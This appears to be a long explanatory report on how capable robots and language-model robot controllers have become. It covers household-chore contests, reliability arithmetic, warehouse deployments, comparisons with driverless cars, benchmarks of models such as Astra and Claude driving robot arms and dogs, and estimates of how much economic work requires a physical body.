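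The robot had to work without human control and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. He wanted an uncut video at normal speed, which ruled out some common ways of making robots look more capable. But the first success won the medal, so a robot needed to succeed at each chore only once.

Holson expected the hardest chores to take a year or more. In October, IHMC Robotics won the first door event with a time of 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics later rolled the socks. On 22 December, about three and a half months after the contest began, Physical Intelligence announced that its robot had completed the other ten. Some accounts credit the company with eleven because its robot also peeled an orange, but the robot used a metal tool and the company doesn't count that one. The robot couldn't do the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

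Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. At that success rate, a company has a better than 97% chance of filming at least one success in five attempts. The robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task, according to Understanding AI.

Physical Intelligence started with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, and trained it further on each chore. To teach it to turn a sock inside out, people steered the robot through 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. Most of the other chores needed less than nine hours. For comparison, the company gave the same extra training to a model that could process images and text but had no earlier training on robot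 data. That model completed none of the chores and got only 9% of the way through them on average.

The earlier robot training clearly helped, and the robots did better than Holson had thought possible with only cameras and simple pincers. He had picked several of the chores because he believed they required a sense of force or a hand with many fingers. He now thinks a camera close to the fingers can reveal a lot about force, because it shows the rubber fingertips bending and the bread squashing under the knife.

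A person who has learned to turn one sock inside out can do it with any sock in any room. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says the robots might fail with a different sock, on a different table or in different light. He thinks each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data. Two steps would turn eight hours of sock data into 800, which is a lot for one chore, though a company could use the same data for all its robots. Training on many chores at once might also reduce the data needed for each.

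In January 2026, Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* set fifteen harder tasks. Three involve eggs, which the robot has to catch, fry, or separate into white and yolk. It also has to clean up ketchup, hammer in a nail and throw a yo-yo. It has to make a bed, fit a sheet and put on a duvet cover, for which it gets 46 minutes. Three tasks require it to use its fingertips to open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback and sort a hand of poker. The other three are to carry a coffee table through a door with a person, take out the rubbish, and get into a car and buckle up.

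More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of the new tasks. That is already twice as long as Physical Intelligence took to do most of the first set, which suggests the new tasks are much harder. But the lack of announced solutions is weak evidence that robots can't do them, because companies may not have tried. Physical Intelligence described its earlier entry as a side project, and one of its older models had already made beds, though perhaps not with the decorative pillows Holson requires.

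The Chinese company Xingdong Era has reported some progress on the tasks left over from the first set. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that its robot peeled an orange without tools in April. BestHub's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives its time as 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot, which used a tool. The company also says its robot turned a key in 49 seconds instead of 66, just enough to meet Holson's rule that a challenger must be 25% faster than the current winner. These are the company's own claims, and neither account gives a success rate.

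### Which tasks can robots do reliably?

For each of fourteen tasks, Rivière and Denain assessed the best robot available, whatever its shape. They relied on published demonstrations, company figures and interviews with roboticists rather than running the robots themselves. They asked how reliable and fast each robot was and whether anyone had shown it working with new objects or in new places.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
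|---|---|
| Early research | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Regular commercial use | Pick and place varied items; navigate underwater |

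Eleven of the fourteen tasks mainly involve handling objects, and of these only picking and placing was in regular commercial use. All three navigation tasks had at least reached pilot use. Rivière and Denain explain that being ten centimetres off course does no harm when a robot is crossing a room, but does when it is reaching for a glass. In the chemical plant, a drone could already inspect the inside of a boiler or a cooling tower but couldn't repair anything it found there.

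Two of the tasks resemble parts of the pump job. Furniture assembly requires tools, parts of different shapes and a plan with many steps, and robots have done only parts of it. Connecting cables inside a PC means working in a tight space with a poor view. No robot had tried the whole task, but one had inserted four types of rigid connector without failing, at 27 seconds each. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. If that is right, robots can handle some flexible parts well when the socket is easy to reach and always in the same place.

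The most common gap in the evidence was whether robots can cope with unfamiliar conditions. Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume they can't unless someone has shown otherwise. Laundry and tidying were the main exceptions. Physical Intelligence's robot folded 50 new items in a home it had never seen. An earlier model, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied new bedrooms, though often not at the first attempt.

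*RoboDojo* (2026) is a standard test for comparing general-purpose manipulation models, both in simulation and on real robots. Eight of its tasks use new instructions but require skills that appear in the training data in other contexts. A model that has only memorised its training tasks should do badly on these eight. Other tasks require precise insertion, where a small error in the robot's path is enough to cause failure.

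Scores have been low on tests that go beyond rehearsed tasks. Even the best version of GE-Act 2.0 failed more than half the time in unfamiliar conditions. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition run in simulation, models had to complete 50 household tasks that typically last several minutes. The winning team scored about 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The tasks were hard mostly because they were long, and one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

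### Why do small error rates matter so much?

If a job has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and any failure ruins the job, then the chance of finishing is

$$P = p^n$$

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. To finish 99 jobs out of 100, it would need to get 99.99% of steps right, or fail only once in every 10,000.

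People make mistakes too, but they usually notice and try again. Suppose the robot can notice and undo a share $c$ of its failures, and that it gets one more try at the step with the same chance of success. The probability of getting through a step is then

$$s = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

If $p$ is 99% and the robot catches nine in ten of its failures, $s$ is about 99.9%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. That is about the same improvement as failing a tenth as often. If the robot catches only half of its failures, the chance of finishing is about 60%.

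Some robots already correct their own mistakes. Rivière and Denain describe one that noticed it had put a wireless earphone into its case crookedly and straightened it. But the formula is optimistic when the cause of a failure persists. A robot that misses a bolt because of glare, for example, will probably miss it again. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as damaging a bolt by forcing a nut onto a crossed thread. And a robot can't correct a mistake it doesn't notice, which is a particular danger when a flange hides the nut.

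A robot doing a long job must also keep track of what it has done. According to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's most recent model has a memory of up to 15 minutes, achieved partly by condensing earlier observations into text, but changing a pump would probably take hours.

Employers can avoid much of the problem by keeping people available to help the robots. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry where a robot running Physical Intelligence's model worked without help 92% of the time. The remaining 8% is about five minutes of human attention an hour, so one person could look after at most twelve such robots. The actual number would be lower, because several robots would sometimes need help at once.

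The same model packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. At that speed, a robot with 99% reliability would need help about every 36 minutes, and one with 99.9% about every six hours. A packing failure also matters little, since the robot starts afresh with the next item. Short, repetitive tasks like this are therefore much easier to automate profitably than a repair in which the hundredth step depends on the first ninety-nine.

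### Where robots already have jobs

Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, but most have little autonomy. Robots that autonomously determine how to handle each object are much rarer, and the best examples also come from warehouses.

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items from storage and stows them in compartments. It adjusts its grip for books, bottles and bags of sweets, works at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't manage something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such jobs are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Figure claimed 95% accuracy for a humanoid that sorted packages for an hour in an uncut video, working at about a quarter of human speed.

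DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at about 60% of human speed and with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. In a commercial laundry, its robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but only 75% on harder clothes such as jeans. Towels and napkins used to be very hard for robots because they are soft, but each one is much like the last.

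Retail robots have to handle more varied objects. A reporter for Understanding AI visited a pharmaceutical warehouse in China in May 2026, where a robot made by Galbot took boxes off shelves and dropped them down a chute for delivery workers. It needed about 40 seconds for each item, and Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast. Training may be a bigger problem than speed, because Galbot had to teach the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked, while a human worker could just read the label.

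Few humanoid robots do regular commercial work. One of the best known is Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, which has carried plastic containers at a warehouse near Atlanta since 2024. In November 2025, Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers there. The work lasted far longer than any demonstration, but it averaged only some 200 containers a day over about seventeen months, and one person could probably move that many in a morning.

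Sales of humanoid robots are a poor measure of how much work they do. The research firm Counterpoint found that over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection. Hindustan Times gives this figure in a discussion of humanoids, and it presumably covers only them, because ordinary industrial robots go mostly to factories. A robot sold for data collection may do a warehouse task all day, but its owner wants the recording more than the sorted packages. The remaining robots, under 40% of the total, would include those in trials as well as those doing regular jobs.

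Some companies already sell a general service instead of a robot. Tau Robotics charges San Franciscans $60 an hour to have a humanoid clean their homes. Loki Robotics says its one-armed cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, although people had to teleoperate them in many unusual situations. Customers may not mind whether the robot or a remote operator is in control, but the company still has to pay the operator. Teleoperation also lets robots do commercial work well before they are fully autonomous, as happened with self-driving cars.

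### What can driverless cars tell us?

In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. Google began its driverless-car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Waymo began offering the public rides with no one at the wheel in part of Phoenix in 2020, and opened the service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. By early 2026 it was reporting more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, which is a substantial business but a tiny share of all car journeys.

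It took 25 years to get from a car that could steer itself 98% of the time to one that the public could ride in without a driver. Holson uses Waymo to warn that a product can come long after a successful video. Even so, the results of his own contest led him to lower his estimate for robots in the home from at least 15 years away to at least six.

The last few percent took so long partly because the remaining situations were rare and varied, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, so a company couldn't quickly collect many examples of each. Mistakes could also be fatal. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

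It was also hard to prove that the cars were safe. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles. The research institute RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe.

Testing a robot that handles objects can be much quicker. By the same reasoning, about 3,000 attempts without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a robot is at least 99.9% reliable at a task. At 165 items an hour, that would take 18 hours. A dropped towel hurts nobody, and a warehouse robot can usually stop and wait for help, whereas stopping a car on a motorway is dangerous. Employers can also fence the robot off from people or change the layout to suit it.

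Driving was automated sooner where companies controlled the surroundings. Driverless trucks began hauling ore commercially at a mine in Chile in 2008, twelve years before Waymo's service opened in Phoenix, and Caterpillar and Komatsu have since deployed thousands of them. Robots may take on manual work in a similar order, starting in new factories and warehouses and reaching older buildings much later. Owners have a reason to start with the new sites, because robots can be profitable there before they can work elsewhere.

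In other ways, handling objects is harder than driving. A car mainly has to avoid touching things, and it needs only to steer, accelerate and brake on any street. Manual work consists of thousands of different tasks, most of which require contact. Developers could also gather driving data by putting cameras and sensors on cars that people were already driving, whereas few workers had recorded their hand movements until companies began paying them to.

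A pump repair in an old chemical plant would combine many of these difficulties. Every plant's pipes are different, so 3,000 successful repairs in one plant might be weak evidence that the robot could do the job in another. The robot would have few chances to practise, since pumps don't fail often. A badly fitted seal could leak toxic chemicals hours after the robot had left, so the plant's managers would probably want much better evidence than a laundry does before letting it work alone.

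## Do gains in general-purpose AI carry over to robots?

People had to steer Physical Intelligence's robot through each chore for hours before it could do the chore alone. No plant could afford that for every repair, so robots would spread much sooner if they improved whenever general-purpose AI did. Binder thinks they will, and his argument has two premises:

1. Doing all remote work requires real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, which means going on learning from experience while at work.
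2. An AI with these skills can learn to operate machines, if it has suitable actuators.

If both are true, an AI that can do all remote work can also learn to operate robots.

### Does remote work require what a robot needs?

The first premise is most convincing for spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Binder's examples of remote work are mechanical engineering and animation. An engineer designing a pump has to picture how the parts fit together, and an animator has to know how a dropped sack lands. But neither has to be quick, since the engineer can spend a day choosing a bearing and the animator can redraw a frame that looks wrong.

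In most remote jobs that need fast control, such as flying drones or performing surgery on a patient in another city, the worker already operates a machine. Counting these jobs as remote work makes the part about real-time control true by definition. An AI could do all the other remote jobs while taking several seconds over each decision.

In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues connected language models from Anthropic and other companies to simulated and real robots. Balancing a legged robot requires about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, at least 200 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while each model generated its next command. Speed wasn't the only problem, because even with the pauses no model got the simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

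Models are also weak at continual learning. In one test, a model looked at a map of a corridor and had to give a robot dog all its commands in advance. On a short L-shaped corridor, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever finished, even with twenty practice runs. These failures don't refute Binder's claim, which is about an AI that can do all remote work, because these models can't do that yet. But they suggest that spatial reasoning may become useful well before fast control and long-term learning do.

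To support the second premise, Binder compares the AI to a person operating an unfamiliar machine, who is passable within a few hours and proficient within months. The comparison may overstate how quickly the AI would learn, because someone learning to drive an excavator has spent decades lifting, pushing and spilling things. They already expect a full bucket to swing when the arm stops, so they mainly have to learn what each lever does. An AI that knows the world from text and video may have to learn to expect the swing too.

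But an AI doesn't have to learn as quickly as a person. Binder estimates that people need at most several thousand hours to master even the hardest machines. A thousand robots could collect 5,000 hours of experience in an afternoon, and a company could copy whatever the model learned to all of them. A lifetime in a body may save an AI some practice, but it may not be essential if there are enough robots to practise.

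### What happened when people gave Astra an arm

In September 2026, people began connecting GPT-6 Astra to robots, which gave the second premise an unexpected test. Hindustan Times reports that Astra, which OpenAI did not design for the physical world, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the claim to a post on X by Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI. Simonian gave Astra an arm, some brushes and a picture to copy, and after five iterations the painting was very good. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) adds that the arm cost about $150 and that Astra watched its own progress through a camera.

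The claim has a first-hand source, but it is an employee's video of his company's product. "Teach itself" presumably means that Astra looked at each attempt and improved the next one, which is much less than acquiring a lasting skill. Small errors also matter little in painting, because a stroke a few millimetres off still looks like part of a bridge.

Repeated trials are better evidence. Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robots, tested several models on putting a block in a bowl with a real robot arm. Its co-founder told Understanding Robots that the success rate rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. Astra also briefly ranked first on the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised robot models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI trained Astra on robot recordings. If it didn't, these results support Binder's second premise better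 than any comparison with human learners.

Astra did much worse when the task required precision. It put the block in the bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20, according to Huxiu. Placing the puzzle piece is closer to what a fitter does when joining a bearing and a shaft.

In such tests, Astra specifies where the gripper should go, and conventional software calculates the joint movements needed to get it there. Astra still has to pause for seconds at a time to reason. When someone had it control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds. Other general models are slow as well. Robocurve found that Anthropic's Opus 5 could put a block in a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, but took seven minutes, while a specialised model took seven seconds.

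Astra is also expensive to use, at about $5 per attempt on a two-armed robot, according to *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026). In that test, run by the data company Toloka, Astra picked out the right object 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots that Astra's abilities had "kind of shocked people" in robotics but that "currently it's not very useful".

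If direct control did become useful, it could spread quickly. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, compares the language model to a puppeteer. The model runs in a data centre and works with many kinds of robot, so a better model could improve every connected machine overnight, without new sensors, motors or chips. Isola accepts that robots controlled by a language model still perform far worse than dedicated systems, but he suspects that engineers can overcome the delays and unreliability. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board. He notes that a robot would still need a small model of its own in case its internet connection failed.

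### Planning for a faster controller

A slow model can still be useful if a faster system controls the robot's movements. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to choose from a list of skills that a robot already had. For a request to clean up a spill, the model would rate "find a rag" as more useful than "find a placemat". A second network, trained on the robot's experience, estimated how likely each skill was to work from where the robot stood. SayCan multiplied the two scores for each skill, had the robot perform the skill with the highest result, and then chose again.

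Berman and colleagues tested a more recent version of this arrangement on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the language models moved the arm themselves, the best one completed 5.5% of the tasks. The researchers then added MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each movement, and let the language model accept, change or replace the proposal. Success rose sharply for every language model, but MolmoAct did better still without a supervisor. Mythos Preview, otherwise the strongest language model, interfered more than it should have.

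Supervision was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone. Several newer models identified its proposals as bad and ignored more of them, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the tasks. A pump room would contain many situations that a robot's fast controller had not encountered, so a general model would have more to contribute there than in a familiar kitchen, but it would also need to detect when not to override the controller.

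The models' plans were also sometimes poor. Berman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real robot dog, while the dog's own software moved its legs. Opus detected a small bin but wrongly judged it to be safely off to the left, and the dog walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, sent the dog charging at a glass door that reflected its target. No model completed a full lap of the office corridors. The models often lost track of the robot's position and heading. In simulation, a compass reading helped more than extra camera views.

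Newer language models are much better at directing simulated robots, though they still have trouble getting them to pick things up. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a November test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, including credit for partly finished tasks, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without knocking packages over. None put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Whenever a robot got a box onto a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between its palms instead of using its fingers.

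### Writing the robot's program

A language model can also write a program that controls the robot without further help from the model. Writing the code may take a minute, but the code then runs as fast as any other software. In Berman and colleagues' tests, several models that could barely control a four-legged robot step by step wrote programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough to show that it was stable.

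How well a model controls a robot depends on the functions engineers have already written for it. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, re-stacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms and passing an object from one arm to the other. In the easier settings, a model could call ready-made functions that handled much of the task. In the harder ones, it had only basic tools, such as one that finds an object in an image and another that calculates joint angles. Models succeeded less often when they had fewer ready-made functions, so some of the success in earlier demonstrations was probably due to the engineers who wrote those functions.

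For comparison, seven of the researchers, each with at least two years' experience programming robots, wrote programs with the same basic tools. Their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time. No model matched that on its first try, though the researchers had been able to test and debug their programs. Most models improved when Fu and colleagues let them see what had gone wrong and try again. Showing them camera images after each attempt made them worse, but having another model describe in words what had changed helped a lot. A system that combined such aids came close to the human programmers on several tasks, without any training on robot data.

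In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside an ordinary toolkit for building coding agents. The model wrote a script, ran it in a simulator, checked the result and revised the script until it succeeded or gave up.

| Simulator | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 120 tasks, some with many steps | 84.9% |
| ManiSkill3 | 14 tasks, each in five random layouts | 85.7% |
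| MetaWorld | 50 tabletop tasks with a different arm | 96% |

A general coding agent apparently did about as well on LIBERO as an early version of Physical Intelligence's π0, a specialised robot model that had some training on the benchmark and scored 86.0%. But the comparison favours the agent, because the simulator gave it the exact position of every object, while π0 had to work from images. The agent also needed several attempts at each task, which is harmless in a simulator but not with a real gasket. It failed every time at inserting a peg, one of the tasks that required sub-centimetre accuracy.

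Knowing where things are probably explains much of the difference between these scores and the 5.5% that Berman and colleagues found on LIBERO. They also gave some models a marker to move around the camera image, which let the models find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. A new factory could supply such information with extra cameras and known positions for every part, but neither would help the robot find a nut behind a flange.

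### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude helps non-experts program a robot. Eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, spent a day in August 2025 trying to get robot dogs to fetch beach balls, four with access to Claude and four without. The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

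Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot dog and its sensors. Online advice on how to do this was often conflicting, and the team without Claude gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The team with Claude also made mistakes. It told its dog to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

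*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 alone on most of the same tasks. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Opus took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four programming tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Opus also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

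But it couldn't bring back the ball. It could get the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it couldn't control where the ball went. The human teams hadn't managed to program this either. They had brought the ball back only by steering the dog themselves, nudging the ball, seeing where it rolled and adjusting the next nudge.

The tasks that Opus did so quickly were remote work involving a robot. It had to read documentation, choose a method and write code, while the dog's own software handled walking. Fetching the ball required repeated looking and correcting, because each push moved the ball. These results therefore support Binder on the programming part of robotics but don't settle his claim about real-time control. The dog's hardware was capable of fetching the ball, since a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it. Ilie and colleagues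 think it very likely that current models could do the same with more time and better supporting software.

The eight staff members formed only two teams, and their times depended partly on luck, such as who found the right web page. An expert in this robot dog would have been much faster than either team. Still, a year earlier Claude could not connect to the dog without help, and Anthropic had not tried to make its models better at robotics in particular. The company has since made connecting easier. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) describes a standard the company released in August 2026 for linking AI to laboratory and factory equipment.

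### Turning a language model into a robot model

The most common way to use general AI in robots is to take a model that already understands images and text and train it further on recordings of robots. The result is called a vision-language-action model, a name first used for Google's RT-2 (2023). Google trained an existing model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to take in an image and an instruction and output numbers for the gripper's next position and rotation. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and produced only one to three commands a second.

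Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) is much faster, partly because it has only 3.3 billion parameters and partly because it produces many commands at once. About 3 billion of the parameters came from PaliGemma, a Google model trained on images and text. The company added a smaller network, called the action expert, to produce the movements. At each update, π0 takes in the camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. The action expert then starts with a list of 50 random commands and improves the list in ten steps:

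$$A_{k+1} = A_k + \tfrac{1}{10}\,v(A_k, k, o)$$

Here $A_k$ is the list after $k$ steps, $o$ is everything the robot has just seen and been told, and $v$ is the network's estimate of how to change the list into a sensible movement. Engineers train the network by mixing random noise into recorded movements and having the network learn the direction back to the originals. The list is ready to use after the tenth step.

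The whole calculation takes 73 milliseconds, according to Understanding Robots. On a robot that follows 50 commands a second, the list covers one second of movement. The robot usually follows about half the list before π0 takes in new camera images and makes a new list. This keeps the movement smooth, but if the bearing starts to slip just after π0 has taken in an image, π0 may not react for half a second. Faster software in the hand or the motors would have to respond in the meantime.

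This method lets some general knowledge carry over. A model trained on millions of labelled photographs can already recognize a sock, but it still needs robot data to learn how to turn one inside out. That is presumably why Physical Intelligence's comparison model, which had no earlier robot training, completed none of the chores.

Model size also limits what carries over. The largest vision-language-action models in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while outsiders estimate that Astra has trillions. Robot companies use small models because large ones are too slow. They therefore benefit from a better frontier model only if someone can fit its abilities into a much smaller one.

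Some companies expect robot data to provide the general ability instead. Pete Florence, who runs Generalist AI, told Understanding Robots that people in the field had worried that their models' flexibility came entirely from the language side. He thinks his company's GEN-1.5 has removed that worry. The model can learn a task from one human demonstration, and when a sheet of paper covered the bowl it had to put a block in, it removed the paper without being told to. Florence has a commercial interest in the claim, and a few successes don't show where an ability came from. If he is right, robots could become more general without much help from frontier models, and their progress would depend more on how fast companies can collect physical data.

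### Can AI do the robotics research?

An AI that never controls a robot could still improve one by doing the engineers' work. One common task is designing a reward, the score that measures how well a learning program is doing. If the reward for standing up counts only the height of the robot's body, the robot might learn to jump and then fall over. An engineer would notice this, change the reward and run the training again.

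Berman and colleagues gave language models four hours and a graphics processor to train controllers for legged robots, including a humanoid. The models could choose the reward, the simulated environment and the network design. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 trained the best controllers, and Claude models generally improved with each generation. However, none of the controllers got the humanoid to stand up. On simpler problems, most models did better when they wrote the controller themselves than when they trained one, probably because training involves many decisions that depend on each other.

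More recent examples are promising but less systematic. Huxiu describes how a researcher gave Astra video and movement data from a real robot, which Astra used to work out the camera positions and physical properties and build a matching simulation. In WIRED's *I Gave My OpenClaw Agent a Physical Body*, a journalist's AI agent set up a robot arm and trained another model to pick up objects and put them down. Ars Technica's *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes agents that taught a whole laboratory of robot arms.

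Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by Robocurve that shows more clearly how large the gain could be. Astra controlled two robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, they succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, the median attempt took 16.6 minutes, and the AI cost about $164 per attempt. Robocurve then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to develop tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. With Astra and the arms themselves unchanged, they succeeded in all 10 attempts, the median time fell to 4 minutes, and the cost fell to about $13.

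Improvements of this kind could come quickly, because an AI can write and test a great deal of software in a day, but experiments with real contact are slower. An AI could compare hundreds of reward functions in simulation overnight, but it would still have to check the best ones on a robot, because simulators don't model friction reliably. Research by AI would therefore help most if it produced a better simulator of contact, and the AI would need measurements from real objects to know whether the new simulator was better.

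### Who makes the plan?

Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robot companies should build skills that last five to ten minutes, and that he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, argues in Hindustan Times that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous actions, AI will already be good enough to chain them into complex tasks. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself.

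Understanding AI objects that planning and doing may be hard to separate, because people often learn things partway through a job that change the rest of it. A fitter who takes off an old bearing may find that the shaft underneath is scored, and should then stop and order a new shaft. If a robot's controller reported only that it had removed the bearing, the planner would then have the robot fit a new one to the damaged shaft.

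The objection matters less for short, repetitive jobs like packing. Even for repairs, people already divide the work in roughly Gervet's way. An engineer in another country can plan a job over the phone with a fitter, because the fitter recognises what is worth mentioning and can describe it. A robot's controller would have to report much more than success or failure, including what its cameras saw and how hard the parts resisted. Fu and colleagues' models did better when given a description of what had changed than when given the images, so the form of the report may matter as much as how much information it contains.

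The robot also has to respond to some problems before the planner can. A seized bolt gets no worse if a large model takes ten seconds to respond, but a crossed thread is damaged further with every turn. The fast controller therefore needs to be able to detect that something is wrong and stop on its own. A general model can then take longer to work out what to do next.

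## How much of the economy's work needs a body, and how far does that limit output?

If AI could do every remote job but robots stayed much as they are now, people would still have to do the physical work, and their labour would limit how far output could grow. That limit depends on how much of the economy's work needs a body, how well better thinking can make up for a shortage of physical work, and how many people could move into physical jobs.

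### Measuring the work that needs a body

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. These jobs pay better than the rest and account for 46% of all wages. They applied the same classification to 85 other countries and found that poorer economies have a smaller share of such jobs.

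They based the classification on O*NET, a US government database that describes the activities and working conditions of each occupation. As they explain in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home*, they used two of its surveys, one on the context of people's work and one on what they do. If an occupation requires daily work outdoors, for example, they assume that nobody can do it from home. They regard 37% as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*

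A job counts towards the 37% only if a person could do all of it from home. The engineer who plans the pump repair would probably count, but the fitter who does it wouldn't, even though he also reads drawings, orders parts and fills in forms. So the other 63% of jobs include a good deal of work that an AI could do without a body.

Other definitions give quite different figures. Kording and Marinescu (2025) note in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that about 30% of American workers need to use their feet or legs, while 34% don't use a keyboard. Manual occupations employ 44% of workers but account for only 30% of earnings.

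Binder measures the work of a hypothetical economy in which robots and computer chips replace human workers. He starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. *AI industrial takeoff*, the first part of his series, explains that he concentrates production in the most important sectors to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. Consumer goods and most services nearly disappear. The economy doesn't need waiters, doctors, teachers or lawyers, because it mainly produces machines, factories and power stations.

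He then uses O*NET to break the remaining occupations into activities, and weights each activity by the number of people who perform it. The last three rows of the table divide the 33% of tasks that require movement and manual dexterity.

| Kind of task | Share of the labour |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | Over half |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% |
| Perceiving, such as reading an instrument or measuring a part | 8% |
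| Manual work in factories | About 16.5% |
| Manual work outdoors, in the field | About 10.5% |
| Manual maintenance and repair | About 6% |

The remote tasks are mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. Binder expects AI to take over machine operation and most perception once engineers add suitable sensors, which would leave the manual third.

Binder finds much more work that needs no body than Dingel and Neiman do, partly because he counts tasks and they count whole jobs. He also groups tasks his economy could drop with tasks someone could do remotely, and he leaves out most physical work that people do for each other, such as cooking a meal or helping a patient out of bed. His 33% is a useful estimate of the manual work needed to build more industry, but a poor estimate of how much of today's work is manual.

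The classification is also Binder's own; he calls the categories "our classifications" and mentions no independent raters. Another weakness is that the method weights activities by the number of people who perform them and ignores how long each activity takes. Suppose O*NET listed ten activities for a fitter, five at a desk and five with tools. The method would count the job as half manual, even if the fitter spent seven hours of an eight-hour day using tools. For trades like that, the manual share would be too low.

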